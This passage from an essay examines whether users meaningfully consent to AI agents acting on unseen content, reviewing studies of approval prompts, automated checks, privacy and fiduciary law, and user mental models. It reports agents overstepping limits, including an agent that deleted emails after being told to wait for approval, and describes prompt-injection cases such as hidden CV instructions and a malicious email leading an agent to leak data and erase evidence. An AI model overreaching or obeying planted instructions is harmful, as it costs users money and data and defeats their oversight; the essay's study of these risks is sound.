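This is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each describing an action in plain language. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to stay alert, whereas Anthropic's testers met a single dangerous command among many routine ones. Yan's participants also had no real money or data at stake, and some of the overreach was harmless enough that approving it was reasonable. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference mattered most, but together they suggest that prompts can work when they are few and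 readable.

Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. This is close to meta-consent, and it worked worse. The group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, even though its members felt as much in control as the others.

The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed most decisions. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. The groups are not perfectly comparable, because people with rules saw only the actions they had chosen to be asked about, and Yan recruited some of them later. But "ask" didn't protect them the way a cautious user might expect.

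In 56 cases, participants were prompted to approve something they had said before the experiment that the assistant should never do, and they approved it in 24. On the view that consent should be renewed, the later answer should count for more, because the person now knows what the agent proposes to do and why. Sometimes that is right, since a sensible person may make an exception to her own rule. But if she approved because she wanted to be done for the day, her earlier answer was the more considered one.

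This weakens the argument from timing. Ana knows more on Thursday than she did on Monday, but she may be deciding less carefully. Clicking "Allow" would probably still give her agent actual authority to pay, because the agent could reasonably take the click as her agreement. But the click could be weaker consent than a careful sentence she wrote at the start.

### Consenting to a plan

Users of Claude Code rejected only 3% of individual requests but 39% of plans, according to Anthropic. This is probably because plans are easier to judge. They arrive less often, at a natural pause in the work, and describe what the agent will do in terms closer to the user's goal. A programmer who can't tell whether one command is safe may see immediately from a plan that the agent has misunderstood the job.

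The comparison doesn't establish that people consent better to plans. Plans may contain more to disagree with, and someone might reject one because she prefers another approach rather than because she noticed a danger. Anthropic's experiment did not plant a dangerous step in a plan. The 39% does show that users engage with plans enough to refuse them often. That engagement is necessary for meaningful consent, and it is largely missing from their answers to individual prompts.

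A plan also has the original timing problem if the agent writes it too early. Before opening the inbox, Ana's agent could propose to read the claims, check each one for approval and pay those that qualify. Ana would agree without knowing anything more about the seventh claim. The plan would be much more useful if the agent wrote it after reading everything but before paying anyone. It could then list all seven claims, noting that the finance system records approval for six and that only the claimant's word supports the seventh. Ana could make a specific decision about each claim in a single reply, approving the six and choosing to phone the department head about the other.

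This works only if the list shows Ana the evidence. "Seven claims, all approved" would hide the only fact she needs, and an agent that had believed the claimant might honestly write that. The agent could instead quote the sentence and say who wrote it, so Ana could judge it for herself.

In some tasks, the agent can't finish reading before it starts acting. A shopping site may show its fees only at checkout, and a colleague may answer a question about one claim after the agent has paid the others. The agent then has to return to the user when something changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* cites an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirmations at intermediate points to a single one at the end.

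The hard part is deciding which changes an agent should ask about. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) proposes basing this on risk, so that an agent reads a project file freely but asks before changing system files. It also recommends letting users reduce permissions as easily as they expand them, and warning them when many clicks on "always allow" have added up to broad permissions. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that an agent could learn what the user wants and ask only when it departs from its expected path, but they consider the right threshold an open question.

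These proposals give different results for Ana. All seven refunds carry roughly the same risk, so an agent that decides when to ask based on risk would ask about all of them or none. An agent that asks about departures from the expected path would ask about just the seventh, provided that path includes proper evidence of approval, so Ana still has to say at the start what counts as approval. If she does, the agent can ask only about claims that don't meet her rule, and she is more likely to read one question than seven.

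### When an automated check answers for the user

Anthropic concluded from its study that most users would be safer with fewer questions. In auto mode, an automated check lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. Since 14 August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or a team administrator had already chosen another setting. In October, the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on those plans.

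If the figures are even roughly right, this is a real improvement in safety. But protecting users by blocking dangerous actions doesn't mean they consented to the situation that put them at risk.

The check does try to take consent into account. Anthropic says it treats what the user's request establishes as authorised, and what the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a program's code) doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them. This resembles the test in agency law because it starts with the user's words and works out what they cover.

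In an early test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed, for example because the user had asked for a general clean-up or had approved something similar earlier in the session. The sample is small and the check has since changed, but software that can detect a destructive command may still be poor at judging how far someone's permission extends. People disagree about that too, as the owner of the summer home and her friend might.

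Other designs would predict the user's answer. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how people decide what data an assistant may use, in order to automate those decisions for them. A good prediction could spare Ana many questions, but it would still only be a prediction of her consent. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. If Ana approved forty payments because she was tired, a system that learned from her clicks would wrongly predict that she wants such payments approved.

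So a user in auto mode has not consented to each action that the check allows. At most, she has consented to let an agent choose how to carry out her request while a second program checks for certain kinds of mistake. That consent can be meaningful if she knows what the check is designed to detect, knows that it sometimes fails, and chose the arrangement herself. Someone who read the notice, understood it and kept the setting has made that choice. Someone who dismissed the notice to get to her work has given the kind of reflexive approval that auto mode was supposed to make unnecessary, and that approval covers every session. On a team plan, an administrator may have made the choice for her.

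If the check lets through an action that the user never asked for, she has accepted at most the risk of that mistake. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a company's customers depend on, which suggests that the check's approval cannot replace the user's own.

The evidence applies less directly to Ana's case, because Anthropic's figures are about coding, where a dangerous command often looks dangerous to someone who knows what it does. A payment to a colleague for a train ticket looks exactly like what Ana asked for. An automated check might stop her agent from sending her mailbox to a stranger but still allow the seventh refund, because the only thing wrong with that payment is that the department head may never have approved it.

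## The view that the provider's duties matter more than the user's consent

The earlier views all give Ana work to do, such as learning the facts that would change her mind, choosing a trustworthy agent, wording her instruction carefully or answering the agent's questions. Defenders of the fifth view think she could do all of this and still not know enough for her agreement to justify much. The provider knows how the agent fails and can change the agent, so these defenders would regulate the provider and rely less on Ana's consent.

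Their argument comes mostly from privacy law, where companies have relied since the 1990s on agreement to notices that hardly anyone reads. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, uses the term "privacy self-management" for laws that give people rights over their data and leave them to weigh the harms and benefits of each use. He thinks this approach has structural problems that individuals can't solve by being careful. Too many organisations hold data about a person for her to deal with each one. Many harms arise when several organisations gather pieces of data over time, so she may see no danger in any single request. She also can't judge the harm of sharing something without knowing what later recipients will do with it.

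The risks of Ana's permissions add up in a similar way. Letting software read her mail and letting it pay colleagues are each modest risks. Together, these permissions let anyone who can email her try to get money out of the department.

In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) goes further and calls most privacy consent a fiction. He has studied privacy for more than 25 years and says he still can't confidently decide whether to use a smart doorbell. To do better than guess, he would have to question the company's engineers, read its contracts with the firms that receive its data and examine its security, and repeat all this for thousands of other companies. He argues that clearer notices would not help much, citing an experiment by Omri Ben-Shahar's team in which simplifying a privacy notice had essentially no effect on how well people understood it.

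Solove also thinks asking people to opt in can make things worse. He quotes the law professor Heidi Hurd, who wrote that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". A company with a record of millions of clicks may feel entitled to do a lot with people's data, even if most people clicked only to get rid of a banner. Approval prompts could have the same effect. If Ana taps "Allow" forty times on a Friday afternoon, the provider has a log of her authorising every payment.

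### Consent as a weak licence

Solove would still keep consent, because without it officials would have to decide how companies may use data in countless situations, and because some people want to trade their data for a discount. He proposes that the law recognise "murky consent", which gives a company only a limited licence that regulators can find invalid. In exchange, the company takes on four duties. It must ask for consent in a way that suits the risk, without trickery, and must not thwart people's reasonable expectations about their data. It must also put their interests before its own and avoid exposing them or society to unreasonable risk.

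Such a licence would let Ana's agent read her mail and pay refunds. A line in the provider's terms would not extend it to training the provider's next model on her correspondence, since people who ask for help with refunds don't expect that.

The duty to avoid unreasonable risk is the most relevant to unseen content. Solove judges a risk partly by what people get in return for it. An agent that can pay any amount to anyone creates a risk that a payment limit would reduce with almost no drawback, so a provider that offered no limit would have trouble defending its design. An agent that sometimes relies on a colleague's email would be easier to defend, because one that never relied on what anyone told it would be of little use to Ana. The duty therefore rules out careless design but doesn't settle whether the agent should have paid the seventh refund.

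Solove limits his argument to privacy, and it is somewhat weaker for payments. People rarely find out what a company has inferred from their data, but Ana can see that money has left an account and compare the payment with the claim. She can learn from experience how her agent handles refunds if it reports why it paid.

His proposal also has a drawback, which he presents as a benefit. He wants companies to be unsure how far murky consent extends, so that using data feels "like walking a minefield". A provider worried about this might make its agent refuse every claim without a signed approval, and Ana would again have to do many of the refunds by hand.

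### Fiduciary duties for technology companies

The law professor Jack Balkin proposed treating online service providers as "information fiduciaries", with a duty to put their users first. Haupt (2020), in *Platforms as Trustees*, explains that Balkin reasoned by analogy with doctors and lawyers, who owe special duties regarding what they learn about the people they serve. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, Balkin (2020) bases these duties on people's dependence on and vulnerability to the companies that collect their data.

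Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed one of these duties in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). In a summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2020), they describe it mainly as a ban on designing tools or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust a company. The duty extends only as far as those people have exposed themselves to the company, so a company that holds Ana's calendar need not look after her pension. In *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (2023), Richards, Hartzog and Francis drafted a model statute that combines a broad rule against such conflicts with stricter rules for specific matters such as data collection.

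A duty of loyalty alone would not have stopped the seventh refund, because the provider gained nothing from it. Hartzog (2023) explained in written answers to the US Senate that duties of loyalty protect against self-dealing, while duties of care protect against dangerous behaviour and the risk of harm. He argued that lawmakers should demand more loyalty and more care as people become more exposed to language models. Ana needs the duty of loyalty if the provider earns a commission on her hotel, and the duty of care if the provider releases an agent that strangers can easily mislead.

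Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, doubt that Balkin's proposal would solve the problems he has in mind. In a post introducing a symposium on their essay, they use the example of Facebook, whose directors already owe duties to shareholders. What is good for users will often be bad for shareholders, particularly when only advertisers pay. A doctor needs private information to treat a patient, but Facebook asks for far more than it needs to connect people. The patient also understands the core terms of the relationship, whereas surveys suggested that over two thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests. Khan and Pozen also fear the fiduciary model would distract lawmakers from the largest platforms' market power.

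In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch answers the point about shareholders. The company would owe duties to its users, while its directors would still owe theirs under corporate law, which requires them to act within the law even when breaking it would be more profitable. Goldman Sachs already has this arrangement when it acts as an investment adviser. Tuch adds that a company's temptation to serve itself is often the reason for a fiduciary duty. In *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, Serwin, Richards and colleagues argue that Delaware corporate law already obliges directors to oversee how their company uses data. But directors owe that duty to the corporation, so it would protect Ana only indirectly.

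Some of Khan and Pozen's objections are weaker for AI agents. An agent can't settle refunds without reading the claims, and it exercises judgement on Ana's behalf much as a professional would. If she pays a subscription, the provider also has a reason to please her that Facebook lacked. But Khan and Pozen's worry about business models applies fully to an agent run by a shop. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), gives the example of Amazon's shopping agent. It can buy from competing websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app, but Amazon doesn't tell her how it weighs its own products against the alternatives.

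### The principal Ana cannot see

Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law lacks adequate tools for the role developers play. Lee calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a persistent, extensive and obscured influence over what an agent does, even while it is supposedly acting for the user. Lee wants to adapt agency law to this incomplete influence rather than abandon the law.

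Some of the unseen content may therefore be the provider's instructions to the agent. If the provider has told the agent to finish tasks without bothering the user, that instruction may do more to get the seventh refund paid than the claimant's sentence does. Ana can find the claimant's email in her inbox, but she can't look up the provider's instructions unless the provider publishes them.

Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) explains why the usual ways of controlling human agents work poorly on software. Bonuses and penalties have little effect on an agent that doesn't seek money, and an agent designed to seek money for itself would have a conflict of interest with its user. Incentives also often don't address the problem, which tends to be a lack of competence rather than motivation. Monitoring is difficult when an agent works faster than people can follow, and even a second AI that kept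 up would identify mistakes but not prevent them.

These difficulties are a good reason to put pressure on companies, which do care about money and reputation. Kolt also argues for a general duty of loyalty on grounds that do not depend on punishment. Without such a duty, Ana would have to write instructions for every situation in which the agent might act against her interests, and she can't do that for emails she hasn't read.

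But he warns that an agent devoted only to its user may harm other people. Ana's agent handles the department's money and her colleagues' bank details, so a duty owed only to Ana would not cover many of the people the agent could harm.

Genasci Smith and colleagues, who raise similar concerns, argue that disclosing conflicts of interest is not enough, because a user may never see the options her agent passed over. They propose that the companies that develop and deploy agents should have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and keep it from steering users towards their own products in ways that materially undermine users' interests. The companies could use data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gave informed consent to another use. They would also need her express consent before certain high-stakes actions. These duties would apply only to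 tasks a user had delegated, starting in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare.

The brief still relies on consent for other uses of data and for high-stakes actions. If Solove is right, few users will understand what they are allowing when a provider asks to train on their data. Users also often approve dangerous actions when prompted, but the brief would limit prompts to severe actions that are hard to reverse, which should help.

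Genasci Smith and colleagues also think lawsuits by users would not be enough to enforce the duties. Someone whose agent books a worse hotel will rarely notice, and she loses little each time. They therefore want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency.

### Binding rules, guidance and drafts

Only parts of this proposal are law. The GDPR's standard for consent is binding in the European Union. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, published guidelines on that standard in 2020. The guidelines explain how regulators interpret the law but do not bind companies.

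As Solove describes them, the guidelines call for a separate opt-in for each purpose. They also list what a person must be able to learn before consenting, including who controls the data, what it is for and that she can withdraw consent. The Board recognised consent fatigue as a problem but left companies to solve it. The guidelines predate today's AI agents, so the Board was not writing for agents that answer cookie dialogs.

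The EU's AI Act is binding too. Kolt notes that it requires monitoring and, in certain contexts, human oversight, although its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Genasci Smith and colleagues object that the Act classifies systems by their intended use, which suits a tool for screening job applicants better than an agent that can do many things. The Digital Markets Act comes closer to a duty of loyalty because it bans platforms from favouring their own products, but it covers only platforms the EU has designated.

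In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The 2024 AI cases that the Stanford brief describes were about false marketing, such as DoNotPay's exaggerated claims for its "AI lawyer", not about agents with divided loyalties. The FTC's endorsement guidelines call for disclosing connections that might affect a recommendation's credibility, but it is unclear whether the agency will apply them to agents. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require providers to register with the FTC and forbid agents to benefit themselves at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft when the brief appeared in August 2026.

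Chinese authorities relied less on users' choices. According to the brief, they restricted OpenClaw in banks, government agencies and state-owned companies, citing prompt injection among other risks.

### Users who want a riskier agent

Some people understand the risks and want the agent anyway. A programmer may turn off every check while testing software on a computer that holds nothing valuable. The owner of a small business may decide they would rather lose £50 to a false claim now and then than spend every Friday reviewing claims. If the law stops a provider from selling them such an agent, it overrides a choice that may be better informed than most. Solove takes this objection seriously. He thinks respect for autonomy requires some freedom to choose badly, and that if the law cancelled consent whenever people knew too little, they would rarely be free to make their own decisions.

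But many of the proposed duties don't restrict users. A ban on secret commissions restricts the provider, and a user who likes free software can still agree to let the provider take a commission once she hears about it. Other duties protect people who never agreed to anything, such as the colleagues whose bank details are in Ana's inbox. Enforcing those duties against Ana's wishes would not be paternalism, because it would not be for her own good.

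Even people who accept a risk usually accept less than it appears. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe a Meta AI security researcher who told her OpenClaw agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported in February 2026 that the agent had deleted emails anyway. She presumably knew more about the risks than most users, and she had chosen an agent that, according to the brief, was designed without safety guardrails. But choosing that agent didn't give it permission to delete the emails, since she had told it to wait.

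The objection does apply to minimum safety standards that hold even when only the user would suffer. Solove defends such standards with examples from other products. People may ride motorcycles, which are much riskier than cars, but vehicles must still meet safety rules. Shoppers may buy unhealthy food but not tainted food, since unhealthy food at least offers some benefit, such as taste or a low price. By the same reasoning, Ana should be free to choose an agent that pays without asking, because it saves her time, but she gains very little from an agent whose provider has left a known security flaw unrepaired.

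### Which duties a user may waive

Ana should be able to accept a conflict of interest that the provider discloses. If she chooses a free agent that earns commissions over a paid one that doesn't, she is the one who pays more for her hotel. She should also be able to let the provider train on her own data, but not on her colleagues' data, which isn't hers to trade.

She should be able to waive the duty to ask before high-stakes actions when her own money is at stake, since she bears the loss and the prompts take up her time. The department pays for the refunds, so it should decide whether her agent may issue them without asking.

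A user should not be able to waive the provider's duty to be truthful about its conflicts of interest and about what the agent has done, because every other waiver depends on that information. She can choose not to read it, but that doesn't entitle the provider to mislead her.

A user should not be able to waive basic protection against known attacks either. A stranger who takes over her agent can use it to deceive everyone in her address book, and she can't easily judge how likely that is. Protection beyond that minimum could be optional, especially if it makes the agent slower or less useful.

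Ana should also keep the power to stop the agent and withdraw her permission. Solove values this power because it gives people a way out even when their original consent was very doubtful. If she could sign it away, one careless click could bind her for years.

The user also should not be able to give up her right to sue the provider. Solove argues that such waivers benefit only the company and harm society by undermining the rule of law.

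Open-source agents complicate this division. Someone who runs OpenClaw on her own computer does much of what a provider would otherwise do, and she can remove protections that a company would have to keep. The case for allowing this is good when she experiments on her own files, but weaker once her agent starts emailing other people.

### What consent still does

On this view, Ana's consent does not excuse a provider that has broken its duties. She still decides whether to use an agent and what task to give it, and she can accept optional risks or change her mind. These choices matter because no regulator knows how she wants her refunds handled. A regulator could require the provider to offer a list of approved payees, but someone who knows the department has to fill it in.

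The duty not to thwart reasonable expectations can't replace Ana's instructions either. Solove bases it on common social norms because an individual might expect almost anything. A regulator would therefore ask what people can generally expect from an agent that settles refunds, which may differ from what Ana expects. If she is stricter than most people about taking a colleague's word, she has to tell the agent. The norms are also unsettled, because people have had little time to form shared expectations about software that reads their mail and spends money for them.

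## What do users believe they are delegating?

Researchers have only recently started to study what people expect from software that reads their mail and acts for them. These expectations matter more to some views of consent than to others. If a user consents to a chooser, she has to be roughly right about what it does. If Ana thinks her agent phones the department head about each claim, she has agreed to a different agent from the one she is using. The provider's duties hold whatever she believes, and defenders of those duties more or less expect her to be wrong. In agency law, her false belief matters only if it shows in what she conveyed to the agent.

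Most of the research is about what people expect an agent to do when their instructions leave gaps, and much less is about whether they realise that other people's words can affect how the agent fills those gaps.

### Learning about an agent from its results

In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use an AI agent for the first time, though most of them used chatbots often. Each person attempted two of three tasks in an hour-long video call: planning a short holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development. They used Manus, a general-purpose agent that can control a browser and work with files, or OpenAI's Operator, and said what they were thinking as they worked.

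Participants in the study by Shome and colleagues generally completed the tasks and liked the agents, but they didn't know what an agent would do with a prompt. The researchers call their hesitation "prompt gambling". Some people typed only the first step, planning to delegate the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote long prompts to prevent mistakes. One person expected to supply material for the slides and was surprised when the agent did the research itself. The researchers conclude that people formed their understanding of the agent from its results because the products had few clues to what it would do.

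This is a poor way to learn about unseen content, since Ana's report would look the same whether or not a claimant had lied. Participants had trouble learning even from open failures. Fourteen of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator often froze without an error message, and many people didn't realise anything had gone wrong or blamed their own computer. Users who miss these failures will probably also miss it when an agent starts acting for someone else.

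One participant said gaps in an instruction go unfilled because "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". This fairly describes what happened between Ana and her agent over the meaning of "approved".

The study covers only people's first hour with an agent, on tasks the researchers had chosen to be easy. OpenAI has since merged Operator into ChatGPT. Participants worried about passwords, invented facts and giving up too much control. None of the reported findings concerns a web page changing what the agent does, but that is weak evidence that participants were unaware of the possibility, because the study was about usability.

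Designers have begun to treat a user's mental model, their understanding of what a system does and why, as part of what they design. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (Liang, Barik and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of design considerations for agents that operate screens. The first version, based on eleven existing agents, covered prompts, explanations, user control, task previews and signs that a task was finished. After interviewing eight practitioners, the researchers made users' mental models and expectations a main heading in the revised version.

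They then checked the taxonomy with 20 people, who asked an agent, secretly played by a researcher, to book holiday rentals or shop online. Some of the tasks involved ambiguity, errors or high risks. This method can show what people want an agent to explain and when they want to take control. It is much less useful for studying prompt injection, because a researcher who found a hidden command on a rental site would ignore it.

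### What sort of chooser people imagine

People may also have a mistaken idea of what an agent is. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 2,702 people in total, describing an AI as autonomous (able to govern itself), sentient (able to sense and feel), both, or neither. The sentient description did more to make people attribute a mind to the AI and to increase their moral concern, while the autonomous description did more to make AI seem threatening. People who read that the AI was sentient also tended to think it more autonomous, and this effect was stronger than the reverse.

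So people infer traits that nobody has told them about. If Ana's agent writes as though it has feelings, she might infer that it also has a firm will of its own and is hard to persuade. That is only a guess, because the participants read about an AI and did not delegate any work to it. But the word "autonomous" makes this mistake easier. An agent can be autonomous in the sense that it works for an hour without supervision, and still lack the self-government that would let it resist a line of hidden text.

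Many users know that text they can't see influences an AI. In the *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) survey, only 11.9% of respondents were fully unaware of system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give their models. Many mentioned the risk of bias, and one believed that companies might manipulate an AI to give answers that benefit them. These people suspect something like Lee's "shadow principals".

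People can easily tick a box saying they have heard of something, so the share who haven't may be higher than reported. A system prompt also comes from a company the user has chosen to deal with. A user could be very suspicious of that company and never imagine that a colleague could also steer the agent through an expense claim for a train fare.

### Who connects an assistant to their email

A fair number of people had given their assistants access to other programs before today's agents became common. Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 UK adults in June and July 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), and analysed answers from the 906 who used an assistant such as ChatGPT at least once a week. Some used it at work, some in their leisure time, and about half did both.

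| What users reported | At work (601 users) | In leisure time (763 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the assistant access to any other program | 23.6% | 15.6% |
| Gave it access to their email | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Gave it content they hadn't created themselves | 39.3% | 34.9% |
| Gave it both such content and access to a program | 12.0% | 8.3% |

The last row matters most because it describes users whose assistants could both read a stranger's words and access the users' own accounts. The survey doesn't show that the assistants did both at the same time, or that anyone was harmed.

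Grosse and Ebert also looked for factors that predicted who would grant access. Among people who used assistants at work, the only significant predictor was whether their employer allowed assistants. How worried they were about security and how well they thought they understood the technology made no significant difference. Perhaps people connected their programs because they took their employer's permission as reason enough, though they may also have weighed the risk and accepted it.

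The survey did ask whether users knew a less obvious fact, that providers can train models on what people type. 53.8% didn't know this, and 76.5% weren't sure whether they could opt out. Providers disclose this training in their terms and settings, and it has had a good deal of publicity. It would be surprising if more users knew that an email can redirect an assistant, but the survey didn't ask about that. The answers are self-reported and more than two years old, and the share of people with connected assistants has almost certainly grown since then.

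### What experience teaches

People who use agents every day might better understand what they are delegating. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude Code records to examine how users' behaviour changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically less than a minute.

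Anthropic thinks experienced users have changed how they supervise, and now step in when something needs correcting instead of approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favorable reading of the same data, in which these users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Interventions increased by four percentage points, which is compatible with either description.

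The most common reason people interrupted the agent, at 32%, was to give it technical context or corrections. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. Others had enough help to continue alone, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Suspicion about something the agent had read was not among the common reasons. It may be too rare to show up, and Claude itself sorted the reasons, but there is no sign in these figures that experienced users are watching for it.

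Their growing trust may well be reasonable, because the agent has become better at its job. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while the staff's interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But a programmer learns very little from months of good code about what the agent would do with a malicious file, especially if it has never encountered one. Ana could likewise process two hundred honest claims and learn nothing about how her agent handles a dishonest one.

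These figures come from one company and one product, which people use mostly for programming. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start. The users in these records also had to turn off manual approval themselves, but Anthropic has since made an automated check the default on several plans.

Even experts may hand an agent decisions they think they are making themselves. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) studied 50 professional analysts as they carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. Such choices often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But because the favoured option was random, the analysts'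 independent judgment alone can't explain why they chose it so often.

Anthropic says people usually assume that the agent does the work while the expert decides what matters. An analyst who believes this misunderstands what she has delegated, even if she understands every line of the code. The researchers supplied the agent's preference in the experiment, but a claimant could supply one through Ana's inbox.

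### Whether an explanation helps

The obvious remedy is to explain how the software works. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people who knew little about AI writing assistants. Some watched a video about how to use an assistant that suggests sentences, and the others watched one that also explained how it works. All of them then had to write a cover letter with the assistant under time pressure. Some of its suggestions contained spelling and grammar mistakes, planted to test whether participants would catch them.

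The researchers expected the fuller explanation to help, and in a pilot with eight people it seemed to. Of the suggestions accepted by those who had seen it, 11% contained grammatical errors, compared with 22% for the others. But in the main experiment, people who had watched the fuller video tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors, even though they understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. The researchers suspect that understanding the assistant made people too confident in it.

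The pilot and the main study had opposite results, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either. The mistakes were also visible on the page, whereas Ana would have to open the email to find hers.

If the result holds up, it counts against the hope that informed users will also be careful. The people who saw the fuller video had more of the understanding that consent requires, but they seem to have been less attentive, and catching mistakes takes attention. A provider that explained its agent well might therefore obtain better consent from Ana even as her department paid more false claims.

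### Noticing that an agent has turned

The experiment in *Are You Sure?* comes closest to testing whether users know that content can redirect their agents. Li, Dai and colleagues recruited 303 people online and gave each of them three of nine tasks, all designed so that the agent would let its user down. Five of the tasks relied on instructions planted in content, such as a hidden note in a CV that changed how the agent ranked the candidates. The other four involved tampering with the agent's memory or tools. In one of these, a malicious email led the agent to send out private information and delete the evidence.

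Beforehand, 97% of participants had at least moderate trust in AI agents to do tasks correctly, and about three quarters said they often checked an AI's work. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. The test was generous because "unsure" counted as noticing.

Each participant received one of three kinds of warning, and 14.1% of all participants noticed something wrong. The rate was 8.6% among those who saw a single notice at the start, 20% among those who saw a reminder with each of the agent's answers, and 25% among those who got an alert that interrupted their work when the output was suspicious. The notice at the start did so badly partly because only 24% of the people who received it remembered seeing it. It was also the warning most like the ones people agree to when they sign up for a service.

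Even the alerts helped much less with some tasks than with others. In a web search task, people noticed a problem 9.8% of the time with the notice and 50% with the alert. In the email task, the rate rose only from 9.3% to 15%. The researchers' explanation is that a search result is easy to check, while it takes real work to tell whether an email is genuine. Ana's refunds are more like the email task.

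People who saw the reminders or alerts but missed the attack often trusted agents more afterward, because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful system.

The paper gives different sizes for the three groups in its text and its tables, so the comparison between warnings is only approximate. It also emphasizes that technical professionals noticed fewer attacks than other users, but with the single notice the rates were 6.8% and 9.6%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

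A more basic limitation is that people can miss an attack even if they know such attacks happen. The participants may have known that a CV could contain hidden instructions but not thought of it while choosing a candidate. The experiment also can't show whether a warning changes what people delegate, because the researchers assigned the tasks and warned everybody.

One finding hints that learning about redirection matters to people. In the groups with reminders or alerts, over 90% of those who noticed an attack said they would be more careful with agents in future. But they said so only minutes after the attack, and people who noticed attacks already tended to trust AI less.

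### An experiment on redirection

It is hard to find studies that ask users whether they know that the content an agent reads can redirect it, and then test whether telling them changes what they delegate. Such a study would not be especially difficult to run.

The participants should be people like Ana, who handle email at work and don't write software. Each would get a realistic inbox of refund claims, an agent that can pay them, and a set of approval rules. They would earn money for every valid claim settled within the time limit and lose some for every false one paid, so that refusing to delegate would cost them money too.

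Researchers first have to find out what users believe without giving the answer away. Asking "Did you know that an email can redirect your agent?" teaches users the fact being tested. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that agents are opaque, adapt over time and act across files, applications and websites, which may make it harder for users to form a mental model of them and for researchers to study that model.

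A better method would be to ask for predictions. Participants would read several emails and estimate how likely the agent is to pay, ask or do something else after reading each one. Most emails would be ordinary, but one would contain a false claim of approval and another would contain a command to forward the mailbox. The researchers would run the real agent on the same emails many times and compare its actions with the predictions. If a participant gives the command no chance of working and it works one time in twenty, the researchers can measure how wrong she is about her agent. Half of the participants should skip the predictions, in case making them puts people on their guard.

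The researchers would then randomly assign participants to three groups. One would get no warning, and another would read the usual line that AI can make mistakes. The third would read that the agent may treat false statements in emails as true and may follow instructions hidden in them, with an example of each. All participants would then decide which messages the agent may read, how much and whom it may pay, and when it must ask first. They could also choose to handle some of the claims themselves.

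If half of the unwarned people let the agent pay without asking, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group, or about 510 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 35% at the usual 5% significance level. That total is well within the range of sample sizes in the online studies described here.

A fall in delegation would not by itself show that people had understood the warning, since a frightening message might make them delegate less of everything. Each person should therefore also have a second task, in which the agent reads only files she wrote herself. If she has understood the warning, she will become more careful with the inbox but delegate about as much of the second task as before. If she cuts back equally on both, she has learned only that agents are dangerous.

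After the warning, participants would make a second set of predictions, which would help explain the result if nobody changes what they delegate. If their predictions are now accurate and they still let the agent pay, they know what strangers can do to it and have decided that the time saved is worth the risk. That would be good evidence that they consent to using an agent that sometimes chooses badly. If their predictions are as wrong as before, the warning failed. If the specific warning leads many people to set a limit or demand proof of approval, then the people who never received it lacked a fact that would have changed their decision, which is a serious problem for the claim that they consented.

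The researchers should also bring participants back after they have used the agent on honest claims for a month. Claude Code's users gave their agent more freedom over successive sessions, and a warning may no longer affect what Ana lets her agent do if she has forgotten it by the hundredth refund.

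## Can the risk from unseen content be described in advance?

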